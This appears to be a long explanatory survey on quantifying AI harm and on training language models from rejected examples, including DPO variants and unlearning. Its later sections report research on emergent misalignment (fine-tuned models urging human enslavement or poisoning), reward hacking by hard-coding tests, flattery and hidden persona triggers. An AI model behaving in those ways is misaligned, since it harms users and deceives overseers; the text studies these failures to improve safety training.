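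In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to measuring harm by comparison with a default action. Suppose the robot knocks a cup onto the carpet just before the cat would have done so. The carpet would have been stained even if the robot had stood still, so the formula above gives no harm. Beckers and colleagues would say that the robot caused the stain, because the cat never touched the cup. Richens and colleagues have an extended definition for such cases, but Beckers and colleagues reply that it gives the modeller too much freedom to choose the result.

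They replace the default action with a default level of wellbeing. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and another available action could have caused a better outcome. The level depends on what people can reasonably expect, so failing to tip a waiter is harmful in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not where nobody expects a tip. Likewise, not getting morning tea from a robot may harm a family that has come to depend on it, but not a family that never had a robot.

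In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern apply this idea to the two treatments, with a cure as the default. Treatment 2 now harms all the 20 per cent of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent, because 20 per cent of its patients die and Treatment 2 would have saved 80 per cent of those. They add that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and so appears preferable to one who gives Treatment 2.

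That criticism is only partly fair, because Richens and colleagues weigh harm against benefit. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so Treatment 2 wins whenever λ is below 3. But in an illustration about drug doses, Richens and colleagues set λ to 10 and 100. With those values, the doctor in this example would withhold treatment and let half the patients die. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the worst case is intractable, but expect most practical cases to involve few variables.

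Both definitions need a baseline that the label "bad" doesn't supply. A parent who labels a trip bad might be comparing it with a safer trip, no trip, or the service the family is used to.

### When the average isn't enough

Minimising expected harm means preferring a 2 per cent chance of an injury scored 100 to a certain stain scored 3, and many families would disagree with that choice. One alternative is to limit the probability of serious harm, for example to 1 per cent. Another is to minimise the conditional value at risk, which is the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases. The table applies all three rules to three ways of delivering the tea.

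| Option | Possible harm | Average harm | Chance of serious harm | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush past the child | 2% chance of 100 | 2 | 2% | 40 |
| Drag a wet tray over the rug | Certain stain of 3 | 3 | 0% | 3 |
| Balance the tray above the stairwell | 0.5% chance of 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 100 |

Rushing is the best option by the average, and the stain is the best by conditional value at risk. The probability limit rules out rushing but allows the stairwell, which is the worst option by both other measures. If the stairwell is the quickest permitted route, the robot will take it. A probability limit doesn't account for how far a harm exceeds the threshold, so it works best when the harms above the threshold are about equally bad.

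Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, found a similar reversal between real models. They gave 11 language models 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three models, two of which were among the 11, score the answers for harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average harm score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 compared with 0.463), but a higher average over its worst 5 per cent of prompts (3.78 compared with 3.50). The gaps are small and the scores don't measure harm to real people, so the result is better evidence that the choice of rule can matter than that either model was safer.

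Rules that focus on the worst cases need more data, since the worst 5 per cent of ten recordings is half a recording. Penalising variation in outcomes is another way to be cautious, but it can backfire. In an example from Richens and colleagues, an AI assistant manages an uncertain investment and can make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens. An assistant that penalises variation never makes the trade, because the trade doesn't reduce the uncertainty. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment.

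An average also doesn't show how harm is distributed. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same expected harm as one that spreads the risk equally over everyone. Beckers and colleagues note that people find the first much more troubling. If the robot always carries hot tea past the same child, the average risk for the household can be low while that child's risk is high.

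### Learning to recognise rare catastrophes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, made an early attempt to learn rare, unacceptable actions from human labels. A person watched a program learn three Atari games for 4.5 hours and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as shooting the player's own defences in Space Invaders. A classifier trained to imitate the person then took over the blocking. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold low, accepting false alarms to miss as few catastrophes as possible.

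The classifier prevented every catastrophe in two of the games. In Road Runner, where catastrophes were more varied, it reduced them from 5 in 1,000 frames to 1 in 10,000, and the program found situations that fooled the classifier. A comparison program that received large penalties for catastrophes, but was not blocked from causing them, never stopped causing them. In Pong, it had to keep repeating them to avoid forgetting how bad they were. Saunders and colleagues estimated that some other games would need years of human supervision. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) extended the approach by training several classifiers on human danger labels, so that the program could estimate its uncertainty, and by checking simulated future steps before acting.

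A designer can use expected harm to set such a threshold. If an injury counts as 100 points of harm and an unnecessary stop counts as one, the robot should stop whenever the chance of injury exceeds 1 per cent. But when catastrophes are rare, even a good classifier mostly raises false alarms. Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 is catastrophic, and the classifier blocks 99 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. About 95 per cent of the actions it blocks will be acceptable. Those false alarms may be worth tolerating to prevent a scald, provided that the robot doesn't treat each blocked action as a new negative demonstration and learn to avoid everything similar.

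### How current safety tests combine the two

Recent tests of language models often multiply severity by a likelihood, but not always the same one. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) uses the likelihood that someone carries out the harm, and found that models refused unlikely threats more reliably than likely ones. *FUSE* (2026) also reports "expected harm", but multiplies the severity of a model's harmful answers by the share of requests it answers. That share describes the model's behaviour, and a low share doesn't make any given answer less dangerous.

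*SciHazard* (2026) grades the severity of a request from 1 to 5, then multiplies the grade by a number between ¼ and 1 that reflects how usable and how new the answer's information is. A refusal scores zero. The vaguest answer to a severity-5 request scores 1.25, which ranks it below a complete and novel answer to a severity-2 request, which scores 2. Even if the multipliers are accurate, this ranking is right only if a severity-5 harm is less than four times as bad as a severity-2 harm, and we can't tell that from the grades alone.

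Other tests use rating scales. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates likelihood and severity separately, from 1 to 7, and judges likelihood for the particular user. Advice to take on a large debt, for example, gets the highest likelihood rating if the user has no income. Yuan and colleagues instead graded GPT-5's remaining failures on a single four-level scale. An answer counts as negligible if its worst possible harm is minor or if harm is extremely unlikely, so an extremely unlikely catastrophe can get the same grade as a likely but minor harm.

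There may be no past cases from which to estimate the likelihood of the rarest and largest harms. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a proposal to use broad bands of likelihood and severity where historical data are scarce. It also describes a study in which cybersecurity experts saw tasks that a language model could solve, then estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that rare catastrophes may account for much of the expected harm, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given level of damage. Its estimates of how much AI would help attackers came from human experts in only one scenario. For the others, it used language models to simulate the expert panel, so any bias those models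 share could affect most of its estimates.

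## How are language models trained on behaviour people have rejected?

A language model can give harmful answers even when it can classify them as harmful. Developers can train a separate program to recognise bad behaviour, or change the model to make bad answers less likely.

An early program of the first kind learned from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic that has run in the American magazine *Highlights* since 1940. Gallant behaves properly in everyday situations, and Goofus behaves badly. For *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the characters' names with pronouns. They labelled everything Goofus did as bad and everything Gallant did as good, then trained several programs on half the sentences. The best one, built on the language model BERT, classified 90.8 per cent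 of the other half correctly, compared with 61.4 per cent for a version that had not been trained on the comic. Twenty people who tried the same task got 81.8 per cent right.

Frazier and colleagues wanted a prior, meaning a starting belief about which actions are acceptable, for agents that would later learn from demonstrations. A prior has to work outside the comic, so they also tested the BERT program on 555 plot points from *Plotto*, an old handbook for fiction writers. It got 74.1 per cent right without further training. That score overstates how well it did, because another program scored 73.7 per cent with answers that barely correlated with the right ones (0.06, compared with 0.34 for the BERT program). Most of the plot points were presumably of one kind, so a program could score well by nearly always giving the same answer.

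Labelling Goofus's behaviour as bad also doesn't show which rule he broke. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) therefore adds a second task, in which a program has to identify the social principle that an action follows or violates.

### Preference pairs and direct preference optimisation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far, so it is a policy, with that text as the situation and the next token as the action. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers change what a model writes by adjusting these probabilities.

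The usual training data are preference pairs, each containing a request and two answers, one of which a rater preferred. In the tea example, the chosen answer might be to go round the bed and the rejected one to go past it.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 as a way to train on such pairs without first building a separate reward model:

score of an answer = log(its probability under the model ÷ its probability under the reference model)

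loss = −log σ(β × (score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer))

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and σ is the same function as in the Safe RLHF cost formula. β is now a setting that engineers choose rather than a measure of anyone's reliability. The loss is the familiar pairwise comparison formula, with β times the score as the reward. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negating Negatives* that each pair's influence on training depends on how badly the model orders it, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

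DPO controls only the difference between the two scores. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts by giving each of the two tea answers a probability of 40 per cent.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 |
| One possible result | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.63 |
| Another possible result | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.63 |

In both results the chosen answer has become four times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in the second, the chosen answer is half as likely as before, and the model usually produces an answer that no rater has seen.

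### How a safe answer can lose to a harmful one

During training, the loss can fall even as the preferred answers become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as the same word with a space in front, but they found that it can also move to answers with the opposite meaning.

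They gave three small models statements to agree or disagree with in a single token, and trained each model on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose the most.

The reason lies in how a model represents words. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that partly captures its meaning. Training on a pair raises the tokens whose vectors point in the direction

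(vector of the chosen token) − (vector of the rejected token).

Suppose a model placed words on a single scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it in the direction of the difference between them, −1 − (−2) = 1, which is towards "Yes". This raises the score of "Yes", lowers that of "No" and lowers that of "Never" even more. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but the model learns to agree. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but subtracting one similar answer from another still largely cancels out what they have in common.

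The same thing can happen when developers try to make a model safer. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most dangerous requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two answers to every prompt in an unsafe set. Another model labelled the answers. Refusals were preferred to compliance, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

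Their remedy is to remove pairs whose answers are too similar. The model represents each answer internally as a series of vectors, one for each token position. For each answer, Razin and colleagues add these vectors up, and then calculate

similarity = (sum for the chosen answer) · (sum for the rejected answer) − (length of the chosen answer's sum)²

Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity, after adjusting for answer length, made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Adding ordinary training on the chosen answers also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well, and keeping more brought the problem back. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't identify the harmful pairs.

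Discarding at least 85 per cent of the data is a large loss, though the discarded pairs were mostly uninformative about safety. A pair of refusals shows which one a reward model scored higher, and calling the other "rejected" treats acceptable behaviour as something to avoid. Training on a different set of answers, which came from various models and were labelled by humans, caused no displacement. These tests all counted refusals of unsafe requests, so they can't show whether the repaired models also refuse acceptable ones.

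### Training on rejected answers alone

If a chosen answer can lose probability anyway, one might drop it and only lower the probability of the rejected answer. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by making the log-probability of the rejected answer as low as possible. As the robot experiments with rejected actions showed, a logarithm has no lower limit, so the training objective always favours lowering the probability further.

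Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves, uses a loss with a floor:

loss = −log(1 − probability of the rejected token)

The penalty approaches zero as the token becomes rare, so training has little further effect on tokens the model has already stopped using. Developers normally combine the penalty with ordinary training on good text, which keeps the model fluent. A program can easily detect repetition, so success at reducing it is weak evidence that the method would work for values.

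Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, get a similar effect by deleting the chosen answer from DPO:

loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × score of the rejected answer)

The table shows how strongly each method pushes on the probability of a one-token answer, which starts at 20 per cent. The strength of the push is how much the loss changes for a small change in the answer's log-probability.

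| Method | At 20% | At 2% | At 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Negative preference optimisation, β = 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Negative preference optimisation, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) becomes identical to gradient ascent as β approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple classification model, the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

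NPO was designed for unlearning, which means making a model forget part of its training data. In the main test, Llama-2-7B-chat first learned facts about 200 invented authors and then had to forget some of them. A statistical test compared its output with that of a model that had never learned those facts, and a p-value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting. When the model had to forget 1 per cent of the authors, gradient ascent performed best after six steps, but its performance then deteriorated drastically. At 10 per cent, the only method that passed the test and kept most of the model's general ability was NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors. This combination passed even at 90 per cent when the balance between its two parts was adjusted.

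The extra training protected the model's other knowledge, and giving it more weight, up to a point, also improved the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model gives fluent answers with the wrong details. That counts as success in unlearning but could be a failure when the aim is to teach values. For example, a model that has forgotten the route past the bed might confidently recommend balancing the tray above the stairwell.

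Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, doesn't need pairs either. It uses single answers that someone has labelled desirable or undesirable, with a separate weight for each kind:

loss for a desirable answer = w_D × σ(β × (z − score))

loss for an undesirable answer = w_U × σ(β × (score − z))

Here z estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model on average. Both losses level off at the extremes, so an undesirable answer that is already far below z has little further influence. The weights can correct for the rarity of undesirable answers, but w_U is the same for a dull answer and a dangerous one, so it can't represent severity. When Zhang and colleagues compared several methods with NPO, KTO failed their forgetting test at both 5 and 10 per cent.

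### Using the model's own answers as anchors

Duan and colleagues wanted to keep the human rejections and discard the human choices, because the chosen answers in popular datasets are often only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones. DPO raises a chosen answer's standing even if that answer is toxic. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), replaces the chosen answer with several answers that the model writes itself:

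loss = −log σ(β × average score of the model's own answers − α × score of the rejected answer)

The model's own answers act as an anchor, because the model must stay likely to write them while it moves away from the rejected answer. Averaging over these answers also limits the damage from a bad one. In the main experiment, which uses 11 answers, each contributes an eleventh of the anchor's effect.

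Duan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one human-labelled pair of answers. A reward model scored the harmfulness of the trained model's answers to 1,582 other prompts, and GPT-4 compared those answers with the original model's, with ties counted separately.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Wins against the original |
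|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | – |
| Gradient ascent on rejected answers | 1.21 | 20.1% |
| DPO on the same human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | 32.4% |
| DPO on the full dataset | −3.16 | 40.2% |
| DPO on human rejections and the model's own answers | −2.97 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | 61.8% |
| D2O without the model's own answers | −0.91 | 34.3% |
| D2O without special instructions for writing them | 1.09 | 21.8% |

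D2O did better than DPO on the full dataset, which had about 23 times as many human labels. Two human annotators who rated answers to 200 prompts also found D2O the least harmful. Their ratings are a useful check because the reward model that measured harmfulness was trained on closely related safety data. D2O also lowered the helpfulness score, from −11.86 to −13.17.

The last two rows show where the improvement came from. Without the model's own answers, the loss is the NPO loss apart from a constant factor, so the first of these rows tests NPO directly on harmful behaviour. NPO reduced harm about as much as DPO on human pairs did, but much less than D2O. The last row removes the instructions that Duan and colleagues gave the model for writing its anchor answers. Some of these instructions told it to behave morally, and without the instructions harmfulness hardly fell. D2O therefore still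 needs good answers, though humans don't have to label them, and it gets them from a model that has been told what good behaviour is.

In a test on another model, Phi-3-mini, Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to select higher-quality anchor answers. Helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while the harmfulness score barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35. This fits Cheng's view that prohibitions can be enough for safety, while helpfulness may still need positive examples.

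### Making the rejected answers worse, or harder

Many rejected answers aren't very bad. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, scored a widely used dataset of preference pairs with a reward model. Only about a quarter of the pairs differed by more than one point, and fewer than one in 200 differed by more than five. Their method, NEAT, gets worse examples by telling the model to act as a harmful chatbot during training. A reward model scores the results together with the existing answers, and the loss combines three terms:

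loss = −log(probability of the best answer) + a × (ranking errors) + b × log(probability of the worst answer)

The ranking term adds up the cases where the model gives a lower-scoring answer a higher per-token likelihood than a higher-scoring one. The last term is gradient ascent again, with no lower bound. The model's fluency depends on the first term and a suitable choice of b, so NEAT lacks the built-in protection against collapse that NPO has.

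On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, NEAT achieved an average reward of −3.43, compared with −4.05 for DPO and −3.91 for RRHF, an older ranking method. When Qiao and colleagues also told the model to write especially good answers, the reward rose to −2.56. That gain was larger than NEAT's lead over RRHF, so the good examples may have mattered more than the bad ones. NEAT also had an advantage because the same kind of reward model guided the training and scored the answers. In an outside check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated NEAT's answer above DPO's on 20 of 30 prompts and below it on six. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

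Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, go in the opposite direction and concentrate on "hard" rejected answers, those that score almost as well as the best one. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, compares the best answer to each prompt with one rejected answer, which it draws with

probability ∝ exp(γ × estimated reward of the rejected answer).

During training, γ rises from −5 to 5, so the program starts with terrible answers and ends with near misses. By the end, an answer that scores one point higher than another is about 148 times as likely to be drawn. A near miss can show more precisely where acceptable behaviour ends, as it did for Winston's arches. But the weighting depends on difficulty rather than severity, so the most dangerous answers are rarely drawn late in training unless they also score well.

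Zou and colleagues tested the method on another 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with 100 generated answers per prompt. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, the average gap between the DPO scores of preferred and rejected answers was 2.72, compared with 0.35 for ordinary DPO. They take a larger gap as a sign of fewer harmful answers. Likelihood displacement is a reason to doubt this, because the gap can grow while both answers become less likely and a worse one replaces them. The two methods' answers scored almost the same on a separate reward model, at 0.430 and 0.431.

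Direct comparisons are more favourable to Hard Preference Sampling. Twenty people rated answers to 30 questions and gave its answers an average of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for ordinary DPO. With a language model as judge, Hard Preference Sampling won 59 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 14 per cent. These ratings measure overall quality rather than how often the model produces harmful answers.

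The method also seems to conflict with the advice to remove similar pairs. Zou and colleagues look for rejected answers with nearly the same reward as the best one, while Razin and colleagues discard pairs that the model represents in nearly the same way. These criteria may not always conflict. "Go round the bed" and "Go past the bed" might have very different rewards despite their similar wording, while two differently worded refusals could have similar rewards and similar representations. Neither study tested whether training on hard rejected answers makes a model less likely to refuse.

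### Does success in mathematics carry over to values?

The strongest evidence that a model can learn from its mistakes alone comes from mathematics. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, had models attempt 7,500 problems eight times each, while a program checked the final answers. In one version, they trained only on the correct attempts. In another, which they call negative sample reinforcement, they trained only on the incorrect ones, using the loss

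loss = total probability of the incorrect answers.

The table gives the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts. MATH is a broad set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder exam with only 30 problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
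| Incorrect attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct ones counting a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on correct attempts made the model repeat solutions it had already found, so it solved fewer problems when given many tries. Training on incorrect attempts improved its first try almost as much or more, without that loss.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at single tokens. Suppose the model gives a wrong token a probability of 60 per cent and two alternatives 30 and 10 per cent. Penalising the wrong token lowers its internal score by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 units. It raises the alternatives' scores by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, in proportion to their existing probabilities. The scores hardly change when the model is almost certain of a token, such as one that grammar requires. Training also stops once the model no longer makes the mistake.

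This protection has limits. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps on incorrect attempts alone, but not in the version that gave correct attempts a small weight. The experiments also used Qwen models, which were already good at mathematics.

That last point matters most for learning values. Before training, the model could solve 96.9 per cent of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so when training suppressed a wrong step, a right one was usually among the likely alternatives. A model whose likely alternatives include good behaviour could benefit in the same way. But if its most likely response after "past the bed" is "over the bed", penalising the first will make the second more likely.

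The labels differ too. A program can check that a sum is wrong, regardless of the other attempts. Models that learn values usually get their rewards from a reward model, and Zhu and colleagues note that developers often subtract a batch's average reward from each answer's reward. An acceptable answer can then get a negative reward because the others in its batch were better. The experiment in which Llama lost refusals had a similar problem, since most of the rejected answers were acceptable refusals that had been judged worse than another answer. Both experiments penalised answers that the models had written themselves, but only the mathematics labels established that those answers were wrong.

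Safety also has a different standard of success from mathematics, where solving a problem once in 256 attempts is enough, so variety helps. One harmful answer in 256 can be a disaster. A model that gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of giving at least one in 256 tries, and a method that preserves variety may also preserve these rare harmful answers.

Zhu and colleagues leave open whether their method works on subjective tasks. The D2O experiment without anchors is the closest available test on harmful behaviour, though it used a different loss and a fixed set of rejected answers. Training on rejected answers alone reduced harm in that experiment, but adding good answers as anchors worked much better. For values, penalising mistakes is most promising where people can agree that an answer is wrong in itself, such as instructions for poisoning someone, and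 where the model can already produce a better one.

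## When does a model copy the bad example instead of avoiding it?

Lowering the probability of rejected answers takes a special loss. Ordinary next-word training uses

loss = −Σ log P(next token | all the text before it),

which falls as the training text becomes more probable, whatever that text describes. An account of a robot carrying tea past a sleeping child therefore makes similar accounts more likely, unless something in the text before it marks it as bad.

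Suppose a model learns from ten written accounts of tea trips, three of which go past the bed, and reproduces those frequencies exactly.

| How the writer marks the three bad accounts | Bad trips in ordinary use | What else the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30% | Nothing |
| "That was wrong" after the account | 30% | To write "That was wrong" after a bad trip |
| "A bad trip" before the account | 0% | To write a bad trip after that heading |

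A comment after a bad example teaches the model to recognise the behaviour as wrong, but doesn't make the model less likely to copy it. A heading before the example does both, but anyone who types that heading will get the bad behaviour.

A real model uses the same parameters in every context instead of keeping a separate tally for each one, so what it learns from bad examples can affect its behavior in situations the examples never covered.

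### Bad code and broadly bad conduct

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered how far this copying can spread. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them.

The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also recommended enslaving humans and suggested poisoning a husband. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it gave clearly malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set. GPT-4o almost never did so without this training. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so less often, and GPT-4o mini did so only when the question asked for code. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

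The model kept writing insecure code even though it could identify the code as insecure. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its own code from 1 to 100, its rating was 15.

The effect also occurs with bad examples that aren't code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and matching sets of correct answers did not. They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. It became misaligned too, even though it never had to imitate anyone else's bad answers.

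### What the teaching control shows

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, and neither became broadly misaligned. One learned from the same requests with secure answers. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

Since the insecure answers were identical, their content alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the intention behind the answer makes the difference. Planting a flaw in someone's program without telling them looks malicious, while giving a teacher a flawed example is helpful.

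A request for flawed answers could greatly change what a reader infers from them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant plants flaws in 90 per cent of its answers, and a well-meaning one makes such mistakes in 5 per cent. One flawed answer raises the chance of malice to 15 per cent, two raise it to 77 per cent and three to 98 per cent. If a teacher asked for the flaws, both assistants would be equally likely to supply them, and the chance would stay at 1 per cent. A language model needn't perform this calculation, but next-word training favours whatever general tendency makes the recorded answers likely, and the request changes which tendency does so.

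The hypothesis has gaps. A well-meaning but incompetent assistant would also write insecure code without being asked, and the control doesn't distinguish incompetence from malice. Harmless examples can also cause the effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned to some extent. They suggest that training still shifts the model as if the answers showed ill intent, but nothing in the answers is malicious.

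The control also turned out to produce some misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retrained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data. Its misalignment on standard questions was still near zero, but when they put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, an average of 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same message, and GPT-4o showed only 0.3 per cent. So for GPT-4.1, the teaching request had partly confined the bad conduct to classroom settings instead of preventing it.

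Mixing in good examples can confine the bad behaviour to prompts that resemble the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When it was instructed to format its answers as Python text, the rate was 25 per cent. In another experiment, a fifth of the data consisted of poisonous recipes, all for fish. The resulting model behaved well when the prompt was about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt was about being bored on a fishing trip.

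### A villain, a missing filter or ordinary generalisation?

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to "personas", characters that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. They found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity along which activity was strongest on text about morally questionable characters and rose after training on bad answers. Increasing activity along this direction made the original model misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

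The removal of restraints can't be the whole explanation for what fine-tuning does. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a forum post, takes that view and compares safety training to a superego that the insecure code broke. But Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. That version wasn't broadly misaligned to begin with, but fine-tuning on bad advice made it so, about as much as it did the ordinary version.

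Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that models generalise from bad examples much as they do from any others. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between a model's internal representation of each of 822 questions and the average for the training prompts. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions that were nearer to that average, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Format also mattered, as rewriting the same content in another form, such as by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

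Li and colleagues take this pattern as evidence against personas, since models they simply instructed to act evil did not show it. The pattern does count against a complete change of character, but it is compatible with a learned tendency that weakens as questions become less like the training data. Such a tendency would also explain the fishing trip.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

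In inoculation prompting, developers try to change what a model learns from bad examples by putting an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour before each one. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model afterwards answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals.

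This is probably because the instruction leaves the model less to learn. In next-word training, the push on a token's internal score is 1 minus its current probability. The push is 0.99 for a bad token with a probability of 1 per cent, but only 0.10 if an instruction has raised that probability to 90 per cent, so training does less to make the model behave badly everywhere.

In tests on insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and unpopular tastes, training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, the spread of bad conduct beyond the kind shown in the examples. With insecure code, a longer instruction that described the subtle errors also worked, but a closely matched version that left out the errors did not. Without the instruction, models trained this way still showed the narrow habit, such as writing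 insecure code, so they hadn't learned to avoid the conduct in the examples.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, targeted the narrow habits themselves. One model learned from programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the answer. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that passes only that test, the trained model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than it did when trained without the instruction. The method also reduced flattery, harassment and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings.

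Inoculation instructions can be unreliable, and small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was far less effective. Most instructions to praise the user left flattery about as common or made it worse. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation instructions often failed to draw out the unwanted behaviour at all, perhaps because the model refused to follow them.

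An instruction used in training to suppress a behaviour can also become a trigger for it. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset in which 90 answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. Models trained on it gave their name as "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time when asked in the format of those examples. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training cut this to 1 per cent or less in seven of ten runs when the test prompt left the instruction out. When the prompt included it, the rate was almost 100 per cent. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also often led the models to answer "Hitler".

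Some later attempts found weaker effects or none. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, cite Wong and colleagues, who found that inoculation only partially protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They also cite Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the benefit to training with any fixed instruction that is absent later.

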